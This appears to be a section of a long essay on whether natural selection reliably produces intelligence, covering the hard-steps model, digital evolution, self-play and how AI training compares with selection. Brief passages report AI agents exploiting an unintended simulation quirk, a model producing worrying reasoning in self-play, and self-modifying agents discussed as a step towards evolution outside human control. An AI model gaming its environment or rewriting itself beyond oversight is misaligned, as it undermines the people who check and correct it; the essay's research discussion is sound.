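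The formula also lets researchers estimate n by dividing the time already used by the time left. Carter first assumed that Earth would stay habitable for about another five billion years, which suggested one or two hard steps. Later climate models cut the remaining time to about one billion years, and Carter raised the estimate to five or six. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, find that land plants might survive for up to 1.86 billion more years. Dividing the 4.4 billion years already used by 1.86 billion gives about 2.4 steps. They point out that fewer steps need not make intelligence common, because even one step could be almost impossible.

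The model's mathematics is sound. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) notes that the same model dates from 1953, when it was used to explain how several rare mutations lead to cancer, and that researchers have confirmed the timing it predicts for cancer. Those findings don't show whether the history of life also depended on rare accidents.

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) estimated how long the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence typically take to arise. They started with no view about even the rough size of each waiting time, and concluded that the typical waits probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. The more extreme figures come largely from the starting assumptions, because the dates of these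 steps on Earth can't distinguish a step that usually takes a hundred billion years from one that usually takes a trillion trillion. They also list findings that would overturn their conclusion, including evidence that a transition happened more than once, or another explanation for the long delays.

Whether selection reliably produces intelligence also depends on which steps were hard. Natural selection needs something that reproduces, so it could not begin before something like life existed. If the origin of life was the only hard step, selection might still lead to intelligence on most planets that have life. Some recent work suggests that life starts easily. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) allows for the selection effect and still finds odds of at least 3.8 to 1 in favour of a quick start, or 8.7 to 1 if disputable chemical traces from 4.1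 billion years ago came from living things. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) puts the probability above 91%, starting from even odds. Brewer and colleagues conclude more cautiously that life's early start on Earth doesn't rule out its being rare. If life does start easily, any hard steps came later, when selection was already at work.

### Whether the steps were improbable at all

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. These seem to fit Carter's model well because each apparently happened once and the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years. Mills and colleagues argue that both patterns have other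 explanations.

An event may look unique because the evidence of other cases has vanished. The ancestors of plants acquired photosynthesis more than a billion years ago by absorbing a bacterium. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing separately about 100 million years ago. *Paulinella* has only three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know the event had happened twice.

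The first lineage to succeed may also prevent others from doing so later. It can fill the available niche, so that latecomers can't compete, or even destroy the conditions in which it arose. Life began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and photosynthetic organisms later added oxygen, which may have made a second origin of life impossible. Something similar may be true of human intelligence, since our species may have helped drive Neanderthals to extinction.

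Mills and colleagues argue that humans appeared late in Earth's history because each evolutionary step had to wait for a suitable environment. Long-term human settlement needs at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level, and open fires need about 88%. Oxygen settled near its present level only 400–420 million years ago, so Earth has been suitable for humans for about the last 9% of its history.

Carter had already argued that the rise of oxygen resulted from one of the hard steps, probably the evolution of sex. Mills and colleagues answer that, in some models, oxygen was bound to rise eventually once photosynthesis existed. They accept that if the rise was unlikely, a version of the hard-steps model would still hold, with geological steps in place of biological ones.

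Their proposal is plausible, but it partly moves Carter's coincidence from biology to geology. One can still ask why oxygen took roughly as long to build up as the Sun will keep Earth habitable, rather than a tenth as long or ten times as long. Mills and colleagues suggest that Earth may simply have been slow, and they don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. They propose testing it by using telescopes to check whether oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, as they should be if there were no hard steps.

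### Intelligence that evolved more than once

Evidence from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits, is much less vulnerable to the selection effect. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they could exist whether or not clever animals had evolved in other lineages.

Several animal lineages on Earth have evolved signs of intelligence independently. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors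 separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can pass the mirror test, in which an animal has to recognise its own reflection. Chimpanzees and other apes are also capable problem-solvers, but they are so closely related to us that they add less evidence of independent evolution.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving this level of problem-solving from a simple nervous system can't be extraordinarily hard. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, gives the evidence less weight because the lineages were never fully independent. Humans and dolphins share an ancestor from about 85 million years ago that already had a head, a small brain and a long-evolved set of genes for adjusting its growth. Because they started with so much in common, their similar results are weak evidence of what would happen on a planet where life began separately.

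This objection is stronger for dolphins and elephants than for octopuses, because the ancestor we share with octopuses was a worm with very little brain. But even that worm had neurons, and their evolution may have been the step that required luck. Shulman and Bostrom also allow that the worm's nervous system may have had some hidden feature that made it unusually easy to extend. They compare this with eyes, which evolved in many lineages but all use light-sensitive proteins already present in a common ancestor.

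Crows and elephants are intelligent, but only humans have built radio telescopes. Hard steps probably can't account for much of this further gap, since under the timing model, more than one is unlikely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But even one would be enough to make human-level intelligence very rare.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, suggest that the hard step was language. They argue that the genetic code and symbolic language were both hard to evolve because a code and its interpreter are useless without each other, so the two have to develop together. This is a conjecture supported by game theory, and it doesn't measure the odds. Mills and colleagues doubt that there was a sharp break, because researchers have found simpler forms of nearly every human mental ability in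 other animals. The fact that we are the only species to have developed technology is also weak evidence that the last step was hard. The first species to do so may prevent others from following, so most such species would find themselves alone even if the step were easy.

### Why most lineages never became highly intelligent

In the 1990s the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that, other things equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". The biologist Ernst Mayr replied that the history of life refutes this. Bacteria, fungi and plants never became intelligent. Among more than 28 major groups of animals, Mayr thought intelligence had evolved only in the one that includes vertebrates and, with some doubt, the one that includes octopuses. Sagan answered that bacteria had become intelligent, since they are our ancestors. But as Lineweaver points out, Mayr meant the bacteria that stayed bacteria,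 which have evolved for about another three billion years without becoming intelligent.

Natural selection does not reliably produce general intelligence, mainly because the advantages of intelligence are seldom the only factor in how a species evolves. Brains use a lot of energy, and a bacterium that divides quickly or a plant that tastes bad can leave many descendants without one. Shulman and Bostrom add that learning is less useful to animals with short, dangerous lives, because they have less time to use what they learn. A lineage can also get stuck with a design that works well enough if every small change makes it worse and only a large one would improve it. And much of the selection on any species is for other traits, such as resistance to parasites.

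Brain size relative to body size stayed about the same in most groups outside the human line, though it rose in birds, dolphins, and hoofed and meat-eating mammals. Charts of the fossil record seem to show it growing steadily over the past 200 million years, but Lineweaver thinks this is an illusion produced by choosing the trait in which humans are extreme and tracing it back through our ancestors. A chart of nose size in the elephant's ancestors would likewise show a steady rise towards the trunk.

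Sagan had a better argument, which Mayr's count doesn't refute. He argued that there may be many unlikely routes to a species that can build a radio telescope, and that together they could make it probable that such a species evolves somewhere on a planet. A trait can be rare among lineages and still appear on most planets with life, just as a lottery usually has a winner although nearly every ticket loses.

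### Can, tends to, or must

We know that natural selection can produce general intelligence because it has done so. That one case, however improbable, is enough for Moravec's comparison with flight to show that such minds are physically possible.

Natural selection does not have to produce general intelligence in every lineage, since bacteria have evolved for three billion years without it. Nor has it been established that selection must eventually produce general intelligence somewhere on any planet with life. Mills and colleagues, who are among the more optimistic, avoid calling the evolution of our species inevitable.

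Whether natural selection tends to produce general intelligence is an open question, and the answer differs by stage of evolution. Several lineages of animals with nervous systems evolved flexible problem-solving, so selection on Earth does seem to produce that fairly readily once nervous systems exist. The evidence doesn't show whether the earlier step from the first cells to nervous systems, or the later step from clever animals to human-level minds, was likely or extremely lucky. People who accept the Self-Indication Assumption will think the whole path was fairly easy, but their confidence is based on that assumption rather than on fossil evidence.

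Chalmers's argument requires intelligence to be more than a possible result of natural selection, but not an inevitable one. Engineers already have computers and electric power, so they don't have to repeat the origin of life or of complex cells, and it wouldn't matter to them if those stages had depended on luck. The evidence for repeated evolution is strongest for brains, the stage that matters most for AI. It gives less support to the idea that any selection process will eventually produce intelligence, since most of what natural selection has produced on Earth has no brain.

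## Evolution and competition run on computers

Programmers can run something like evolution on a small scale, although biologists cannot rerun the original. Since the early 1990s, researchers have let programs copy themselves, mutate and compete inside computers. They have also trained AI systems by making them play against one another and, more recently, used language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to propose the mutations. These experiments show what a struggle produces when people deliberately set it up, in environments far simpler than nature.

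### Programs that compete for memory and processor time

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer full of programs that copy themselves. The programs need processor time and memory, which Ray compared to energy and space. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions and did nothing except copy itself. The simulated processors made occasional errors, so some copies differed from their parents. The memory had room for about 750 programs of that length, and when it filled up, Tierra deleted some, usually the oldest. The programs that copied themselves fastest became more common without Ray scoring them or choosing between them.

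Parasites soon appeared. Tierra stopped programs from overwriting one another, but it let them run one another's instructions. A mutant that had lost its own copying instructions could reproduce by running a neighbour's, and it took less time to copy because it was only about half as long as the original program. As parasites spread, programs that resisted them gained an advantage. Hyper-parasites then appeared, which got parasites to spend their processor time copying the hyper-parasite instead. Later, groups of programs evolved that could reproduce only with one another's help, followed by cheats that exploited them.

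Parasitism in Tierra is a clear example of a selfish trait that evolved without anyone intending it. But the parasite was a simpler program than its ancestor and couldn't copy itself alone. Here a struggle for resources produced exploitation but nothing like intelligence. Ray used a simulated computer partly because programs evolving in the code of real machines might become viruses that would be hard to eradicate.

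Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created in 1993, also lets researchers reward programs for useful work. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that a program that completes a task, such as adding two numbers, receives extra processor time, so it copies itself sooner. In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* to examine whether small mutations can build up a complicated ability. They rewarded programs for performing nine logical functions, the hardest of which was comparing two numbers digit by digit and marking where they match.

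The hardest function evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler functions also earned rewards, but in none of 50 when it was the only one rewarded. The successful populations took different routes, and no particular intermediate step was essential. The first programs to perform a complex function differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, because earlier mutations had already put most of the parts in place. Some of those earlier mutations were harmful when they appeared, so a lineage that seems stuck can sometimes improve after first getting worse.

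In this Avida experiment, selection built a complex ability when the partial versions were also useful, and failed when they weren't. This shows why a smooth path of small improvements matters so much in the debate about how easily intelligence evolves. The researchers created the path themselves by deciding what to reward, so the experiment can't show how often such a path to brains exists in nature.

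*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014) reports that populations in Avida developed more complex traits when they evolved alongside parasites. In this version of Avida, a parasite infects a host by performing the same logical function as the host, and then takes some of the host's processor time. A host can escape by switching to a function that its parasites don't perform. Since parasites catch up with the easy functions first, hosts gain by evolving harder ones.

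Growth in complexity nevertheless stalled in both systems. Ray hoped to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, the period when most major groups of animals appeared. But shorter programs copy faster, so Tierra's programs often became shorter. In *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life* (1994), Kurt Thearling and Ray called the step from single-celled to multi-cellular forms one of the greatest challenges for such systems. Their programs evolved to run more of their instructions in parallel, but remained far simpler than animals. Avida's list of rewards limited its programs' growth, because a program that performs all nine functions has little left to gain except speed, unless parasites or other programs keep changing what is useful.

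These simulations show that copying, mutation and scarce resources are not enough by themselves to make complexity keep growing. The worlds were tiny and ran for a short time, so they don't rule out that competition could produce intelligence.

### When an opponent sets the difficulty

One way to keep a task from running out of new challenges is to use an opponent. Suppose two beginners play chess only with each other. At first, either can win by taking undefended pieces. Once one of them learns to defend, the other gains by learning something new, such as attacking two pieces at once, which gives the first player a reason to learn how to respond. Both end up playing much better without a teacher to set harder exercises, although neither wins more often than before.

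*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) relates this process to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that organisms must keep evolving just to maintain their fitness while others change. AI researchers use the same process in self-play, in which a system trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. They usually combine it with reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score. Self-play helped AI systems master backgammon, Go and the computer game StarCraft II.

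In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored whenever no seeker could see any of them, and seekers scored whenever they could see one. Neither team scored for using objects. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. Chasing no longer worked, so seekers did better if they pushed a ramp against the wall and climbed over, and after another 75 million games this was common. The hiders then learned to take the ramps away before the seekers could move. After about 380 million games, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, using a quirk of the simulated physics that the researchers had not expected. Finally, the hiders learned to lock every box in place.

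After that, new strategies stopped appearing, probably because the simple world offered few others. The team also gave the trained agents five new tasks, including counting objects and building from a plan. The agents did only slightly better than untrained ones, and only on some tasks. Learning to move boxes in order to hide apparently didn't give them a general understanding of boxes.

DeepMind tried to overcome this narrowness by training agents on many different games. Its 2021 XLand project used about 700,000 games in some 4,000 simulated worlds, where agents played alongside others whose goals could conflict or coincide with their own. The system gave each agent tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it, and periodically replaced weaker agents with copies of stronger ones. The resulting agents made progress on nearly all of a set of games they had never played, including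 versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. All of these games, however, used the same physics and similar objects. Training on varied games produced broader skills than training on a single contest did, but DeepMind demonstrated those skills only inside XLand.

### Self-play with language models

More recent work uses self-play to improve language models that have already learned from large amounts of human text. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a negotiation game. In each game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The same model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move, and reinforcement learning made winning play more likely.

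The researchers also trained models against fixed opponents, and the results show how much it mattered that the self-play opponent kept improving. A model training against one version of Google's Gemini won none of its games at an early stage and 62.5% of them by the end. But its scores on reasoning tests levelled off, apparently because it could win by exploiting Gemini's weaknesses without learning more. The self-play model won between 50% and 52% of its games against a slightly older version of itself throughout training, and its reasoning scores rose further. Performance collapsed when a model trained against an opponent that moved at random.

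Training on the games improved results on tests unrelated to games. One model's average on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its average only to 39.7%. To find out what had carried over, Liu and colleagues used another language model to search the written reasoning for particular patterns. Working through a problem case by case appeared in 72% of games late in training and in 71% of mathematics solutions. Calculating the average result of a gamble appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics solutions, as expected, since fewer mathematics problems call for it.

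Other results suggest that the benefit is limited. A Llama model already trained to follow instructions improved only from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a model already trained to reason improved from 60.4% to 61.8%. Skills also carried over unevenly between games. When models that had each trained on a single game played each other at a new dice game, the poker specialist won 91.7% of its matches and the negotiation specialist won 1.1%.

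A comparison on six games suggests another reason for caution. Against a fixed opponent, the original model won 18.7% of the time and the self-play model won 59.5%, but a model given ordinary instruction training instead of self-play won 57.6%. The original model also did worse at tic-tac-toe than a player choosing moves at random. So part of what the model learned from self-play was probably how to give usable answers, which models also learn from other training.

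Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, replaced the opponent with someone to set problems. A single language model alternates between writing programming puzzles and solving them, and the programming language Python checks the answers. A puzzle might give a program and ask for its output, give the output and ask for an input that would produce it, or give examples and ask for the program. The solver earns 1 point for a correct answer. The setter's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds over several attempts:

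reward for setting a puzzle = 1 − success rate, or 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds

The setter earns 0.875 if the solver gets a puzzle right once in eight attempts, but only 0.125 if it succeeds seven times. As the solver improves, the same puzzles earn less, so the setter does better by writing harder ones. This produces the same kind of escalation as a contest, but neither role benefits from the other's complete defeat, because an impossible puzzle earns nothing.

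The training used no problems written by people, yet one medium-sized model improved its average on mathematics tests from 23.9% to 39.1%. The same method raised a Llama model's average only from 3.4% to 6.8%. Among related models, larger ones gained more. One model fell from 73.2% to 71.3% on a standard coding test while improving on most others. These differences suggest that self-play builds on abilities a model already has, and the "zero" in the title refers only to the self-play stage. Zhao and colleagues also report that the Llama model occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment". These isolated examples don't establish that self-play gave the model new aims, because it had first learned from human writing.

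### Programs evolved to destroy one another

Kumar and colleagues came closer to a deliberate struggle for dominance. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a memory of about 8,000 cells and compete to crash one another. A warrior can write an instruction into memory that stops any opponent that runs it. Each battle has a fixed number of points, spread evenly over its length, and the warriors still running at each moment split that moment's points. When two are running, each gets half. If one crashes the other, it gets all the points from then on, so a warrior gains both by surviving and by eliminating its rivals.

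A language model wrote the warriors and modified them. Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors that people had designed. Against 96.3% of the human designs, at least one evolved warrior won or drew. But the average evolved warrior won or drew against only 27.9% of them, because it had adapted to a single opponent. Without evolution, a warrior written by the language model beat 1.7% on average.

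They then ran the process in rounds, with each new warrior evolving against the champions of earlier rounds. Over the rounds, champions became better at beating human designs they had never faced. When each round used only the latest champion as the opponent, the warriors often formed cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Competition can therefore keep producing change without much progress. Using up to ten past champions reduced the number of these cycles by 77%.

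The 96 separate runs, which began with different warriors, also drifted towards similar behaviour, even though the programs' code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution. It is modest evidence that competition can lead to the same outcome from different starting points. But the tendency was weak and visible only across many runs. The runs also shared a language model, game and scoring, so they were much less independent than they look, just as animals with a common ancestor are.

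Here the researchers directly rewarded survival and the elimination of rivals, and got programs that were good at both. They measured generality only against other Core War programs. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the programs became able to solve other kinds of problem, or that they had any goals. Most of the intelligence in the process belonged to the language model that wrote the programs, and the battles did not change that model.

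### Who decides which programs are copied

Engineers also use evolution to solve practical problems, usually without a battle. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, evolves computer programs in a loop. Drawing on *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), one can set out the steps as follows:

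1. A person describes the problem, supplies a starting program and usually provides an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far and asks language models to change them.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. The best programs that work correctly join the collection, and the loop returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve also keeps a varied collection of programs, since one that scores poorly now may lead to a better one later. It has found better methods for scheduling computing jobs, designing chips and multiplying matrices. This loop meets Lewontin's conditions, but the variation comes from a language model prompted to improve the program, and a person decides what counts as an improvement.

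Writing a good score takes work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often learned what they needed to specify only after seeing early results.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies a similar loop to the AI agent that writes the code. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for an AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that the newer system replaces the proof with a test. The system picks a coding agent from an archive and has it modify its own code to produce a new agent. It then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it works well enough. The next parent can come from anywhere in the archive, so a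 branch that looked unpromising can still produce a strong descendant.

In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), only the software around the language model changes, such as the tools it uses to edit files. The agents can't change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Boudry adds in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the two sets of programming problems that largely determine which agents reproduce. Müller and colleagues nonetheless see the system as a step towards evolution outside human control.

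Some later systems give up part of this control. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs, which is closer to biological fitness than the agent's own test score. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two others, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. An agent that can rewrite how it produces offspring still doesn't necessarily decide which offspring survive. As long as the test stays fixed, a program gains nothing from being better at surviving than at solving the test problems.

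Tierra had no such test, and parasites evolved. Ray thought it was essential to leave programs free to exploit one another, because they would then find ways of succeeding that no programmer would think of. But this freedom also means that nobody can steer the result. Avida, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine allowed less of this freedom, and they produced the useful abilities their designers had asked for.

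### The cost of repeating evolution

All these experiments were tiny compared with the history of life, so a large enough simulation might eventually produce general intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing such a simulation would take if it covered only the period since nervous systems appeared.

Most of the animals involved are small. About 10^19 insects are alive today, and if each has 10^5 neurons, like a fruit fly, they have 10^24 neurons between them. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10^25. They then imagined simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, with the whole simulation finishing in one year. The computing speed required is:

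10^25 neurons × 10^9 simulated years per real year × operations per second for each neuron

The last number depends on how detailed the neuron model must be. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations per second, and a realistic electrical model needs about 1.2 million. More detailed models could need up to 10,000 times as many as the electrical model, while models that treat groups of neurons as units might need only a thousandth as many as the simple one. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The upper figure assumes about 10^10 operations per second for each neuron. The lower figure looks too small, because even one operation per second for each neuron gives 10^34.

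These figures are in operations per second, but researchers usually measure AI training by the total number of operations. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the published range amounts to 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations.

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate as part of a forecast of when AI would transform the world. Cotra's central figure was about 10^41 operations, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes as the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons. With Shulman and Bostrom's count of neurons, that is about one operation per neuron every three seconds, so Cotra's estimate assumes either much less computing per neuron than theirs or fewer neurons.

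As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Companies don't always disclose such figures, and Poleg cautions in *Frontier training compute* that estimates for recent models are uncertain. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The table shows how far Grok 4's training falls short of each estimate, and how long growth at that rate would take to close the gap.

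| Estimate | Total operations | Multiple of Grok 4's training | Years of fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low | 3 × 10^38 | 600 billion | 17 |
| Cotra | 10^41 | 200 trillion | 20 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high | 3 × 10^51 | 6 × 10^24 | 35 |

The last column is a calculation rather than a forecast, because some of the growth has come from developers spending more on each run, and they can't multiply their spending indefinitely. In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom thought that even a century of hardware progress at the rate of that time would not be enough.

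Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by avoiding some of nature's waste. They could discard mutations that are known to be lethal, reward intelligence directly instead of survival in general, and test a candidate in minutes instead of simulating its whole life. Experiments with Avida showed how much rewarding useful intermediate steps can help. Shulman and Bostrom say that such changes might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they have no good way to tell which.

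Reducing Cotra's figure of 10^41 operations by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10^36, which is two billion times the amount used to train Grok 4. A reduction of 15 orders leaves 10^26, less than developers have already used, and a reduction of 25 leaves 10^16, which an ordinary computer could finish in about a day. These estimates therefore can't show whether evolving a mind artificially is feasible.

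The estimates also count only what happens inside nervous systems, and leave out the bodies and surroundings that the animals would need. Animals evolved in a detailed physical world, which engineers would have to simulate or replace with something simpler. Shulman and Bostrom think a simpler world would probably do, and might work better if its designers built it to reward abstract reasoning. The estimates also assume that one planet's worth of evolution is enough, which would be wrong under Hard Intelligence.

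AI developers built today's language models without trying to repeat evolution. They started from text that people had already written, which let them use far less computing than even the lowest estimate in the table.

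## How general AI systems were produced, compared with natural selection

Developers make a leading AI model in three main stages. They train it to predict text, then train it on tasks that a grader scores. Finally, they decide whether to release it, and customers decide whether to use it. Each stage involves variation and some kind of selection, but finished AI systems compete with one another only in the last. How far this resembles natural selection depends on what varies at each stage, what carries over to the next version, and who or what selects.

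### How developers make a leading model

OpenAI and Anthropic publish only outlines of their methods. A team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published far more about six language models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), including the training data and code. The largest of the six has about 375 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how a model responds.

The first stage, pre-training, uses most of the computing. Software breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The error depends on how unlikely the model made the real next token:

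error in bits = −log₂(probability given to the real next token)

If the model gave that token a probability of 1/8, the error is 3 bits. If it gave 1/4, the error is 2 bits. Gradient descent, which is training that repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, then works as follows. For every parameter, the software calculates how much the error would rise or fall if the parameter were slightly higher. This number is the slope. The software then changes all the parameters at once:

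new value = old value − step size × slope

The K2 team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific writing and text in many languages, then on about 1.9 trillion tokens that it had chosen more carefully. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text.

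Pre-training makes a series of small adjustments to a single set of parameters, whereas natural selection acts on a population. People choose the text used for training. The K2 team, for example, picked its mixture by predicting how well a full-sized model trained on it would do on standard tests.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the K2 team trained five specialist versions of its largest model, one each for search, office work, using software tools, scientific reasoning, and following instructions. Each specialist attempted tasks in a setting such as a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the results. The team then merged the specialists by combining their parameters, which took a few minutes and kept most of what each had gained. Finally, the team trained the merged model to imitate demonstrations of tasks it still did badly.

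Companies describe similar training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its models learn to reason before they answer through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes further training towards the values in a written constitution, and mentions paid workers who help improve models by choosing between answers. At this stage, the variation is mainly among attempts by the same model, so no AI system gains by beating another, except in self-play.

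Finally, developers decide which models people can use. OpenAI now lets its own staff use a model only after the model passes tests of whether it behaves as intended. Customers then choose among the models on sale. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the model's test scores with those of OpenAI's and Google's models and announces a price cut from $10 to $8 per million input tokens. A popular model runs as many identical copies, while developers withdraw models that fall behind. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) announced that newer models would replace GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT.

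An AI model can stay in use partly because it is less capable than a newer one, as Opus 4.8 has. When Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity, most Claude applications send it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic considers less dangerous because it is less capable.

A commercial model can inherit from earlier models indirectly. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra was trained partly on material generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 but is not a modified version of an earlier model. OpenAI may also train on people's conversations in ChatGPT, so customers can influence a later model through what they write as well as what they buy.

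| Process | What varies | What carries over | What does the selecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Organisms' heritable traits | Genes, from parents to offspring | Differences in the number of offspring |
| Pre-training | One model's parameters over time | All the parameters, slightly adjusted | Error on text that developers chose |
| Reinforcement learning | A model's attempts at tasks | The parameters, adjusted to favour high-scoring attempts | Graders that developers built or hired |
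| Release and use | Finished models | Designs, code, data and sometimes parameters | Developers, then customers |

### What each process learns from failure

*The Resource Frame*, which Drexler substantially revised in January 2026, presents failure as one of the main differences between gradient descent and natural selection. In gradient descent, even a useless intermediate version of a model provides information about how to improve it, whereas the paper argues that a failed organism contributes nothing except the removal of its genes.

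When slugs ate a seedling in Darwin's plot, its death removed one set of genes, but whether a bitter taste, a thicker stem or a different spot would have saved it had no effect on what the next generation inherited. Natural selection favors bitterness only if some seedlings are more bitter than others and, over many deaths, leave more offspring. By contrast, when a language model makes a bad prediction during training, the software calculates how each of the model's billions of parameters contributed to the error and changes all of them.

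Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved that selection can accumulate only a limited amount of information in a population's genomes per generation. The information comes from differences in fitness, so a population whose members are all equally fit gains none.

Pre-training and reinforcement learning also differ greatly in how much information they provide. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn about 3 bits from each token for most of pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a task that the model either passes or fails provides at most 1 bit per attempt, which it reaches when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds nine times in ten, the average falls to about 0.47 bits, because success is expected. An attempt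 at a hard reasoning problem may take 10,000 tokens, and a long software task may take a million. Per token, the reasoning problem therefore provides at least 30,000 times less information than pre-training, and the software task at least 3 million times less.

In this respect, reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection, since surviving or dying is also a single result for a whole life. But these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and they don't measure how useful the information is. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can succeed with so little information because all of it concerns the task. Much of what a model learns in pre-training, such as the exact wording of an online comment, is of little use.

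The mathematics of the two processes is much more alike than Drexler's contrast suggests. The evolutionary biologist Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that natural selection and gradient descent are special cases of the same equation. The covariance term in the Price equation can be rewritten as a slope multiplied by a variance:

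change in mean trait due to selection = slope of relative fitness × variance of the trait

In the earlier example, half the population has a trait and leaves 1.2 offspring each, while the rest leave 1.0. The slope is about 0.18 and the variance is 0.25, and multiplying them gives 0.045, the same as before. Gradient descent also multiplies a slope by another number, the step size. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) similarly calls a standard equation for the evolution of several traits at once "literally gradient ascent", which means climbing a slope instead of descending one. It also cites work showing that one evolutionary algorithm becomes equivalent to a common form of gradient descent in a limiting case.

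The two processes obtain the slope differently. Natural selection needs a population of variants and can't improve a trait that doesn't vary, whereas gradient descent can calculate the slope for every parameter from a single network. This makes it practical to adjust hundreds of billions of parameters, but it doesn't make the process fundamentally different. Frank stresses that the equation only describes change and contains no assumption about what counts as good performance. The shared mathematics therefore gives no reason to expect AI systems to have animal-like goals, because the slope leads towards more offspring in natural selection and towards better predictions or higher scores in gradient descent.

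### Darwinian spaces

Godfrey-Smith proposed a more systematic way to compare such processes, called Darwinian spaces. It places each process on several scales, with clear cases of Darwinian evolution near the same end of all of them. Boudry and Friederich, who apply the idea to AI, include these scales: how accurate copying is, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, how far reproduction is limited to specialised cells, and how much an individual's success depends on its own features. Slime moulds are an intermediate case because they have no clear division between reproductive cells and other cells. Empires are another because they can outgrow their rivals without producing offspring.

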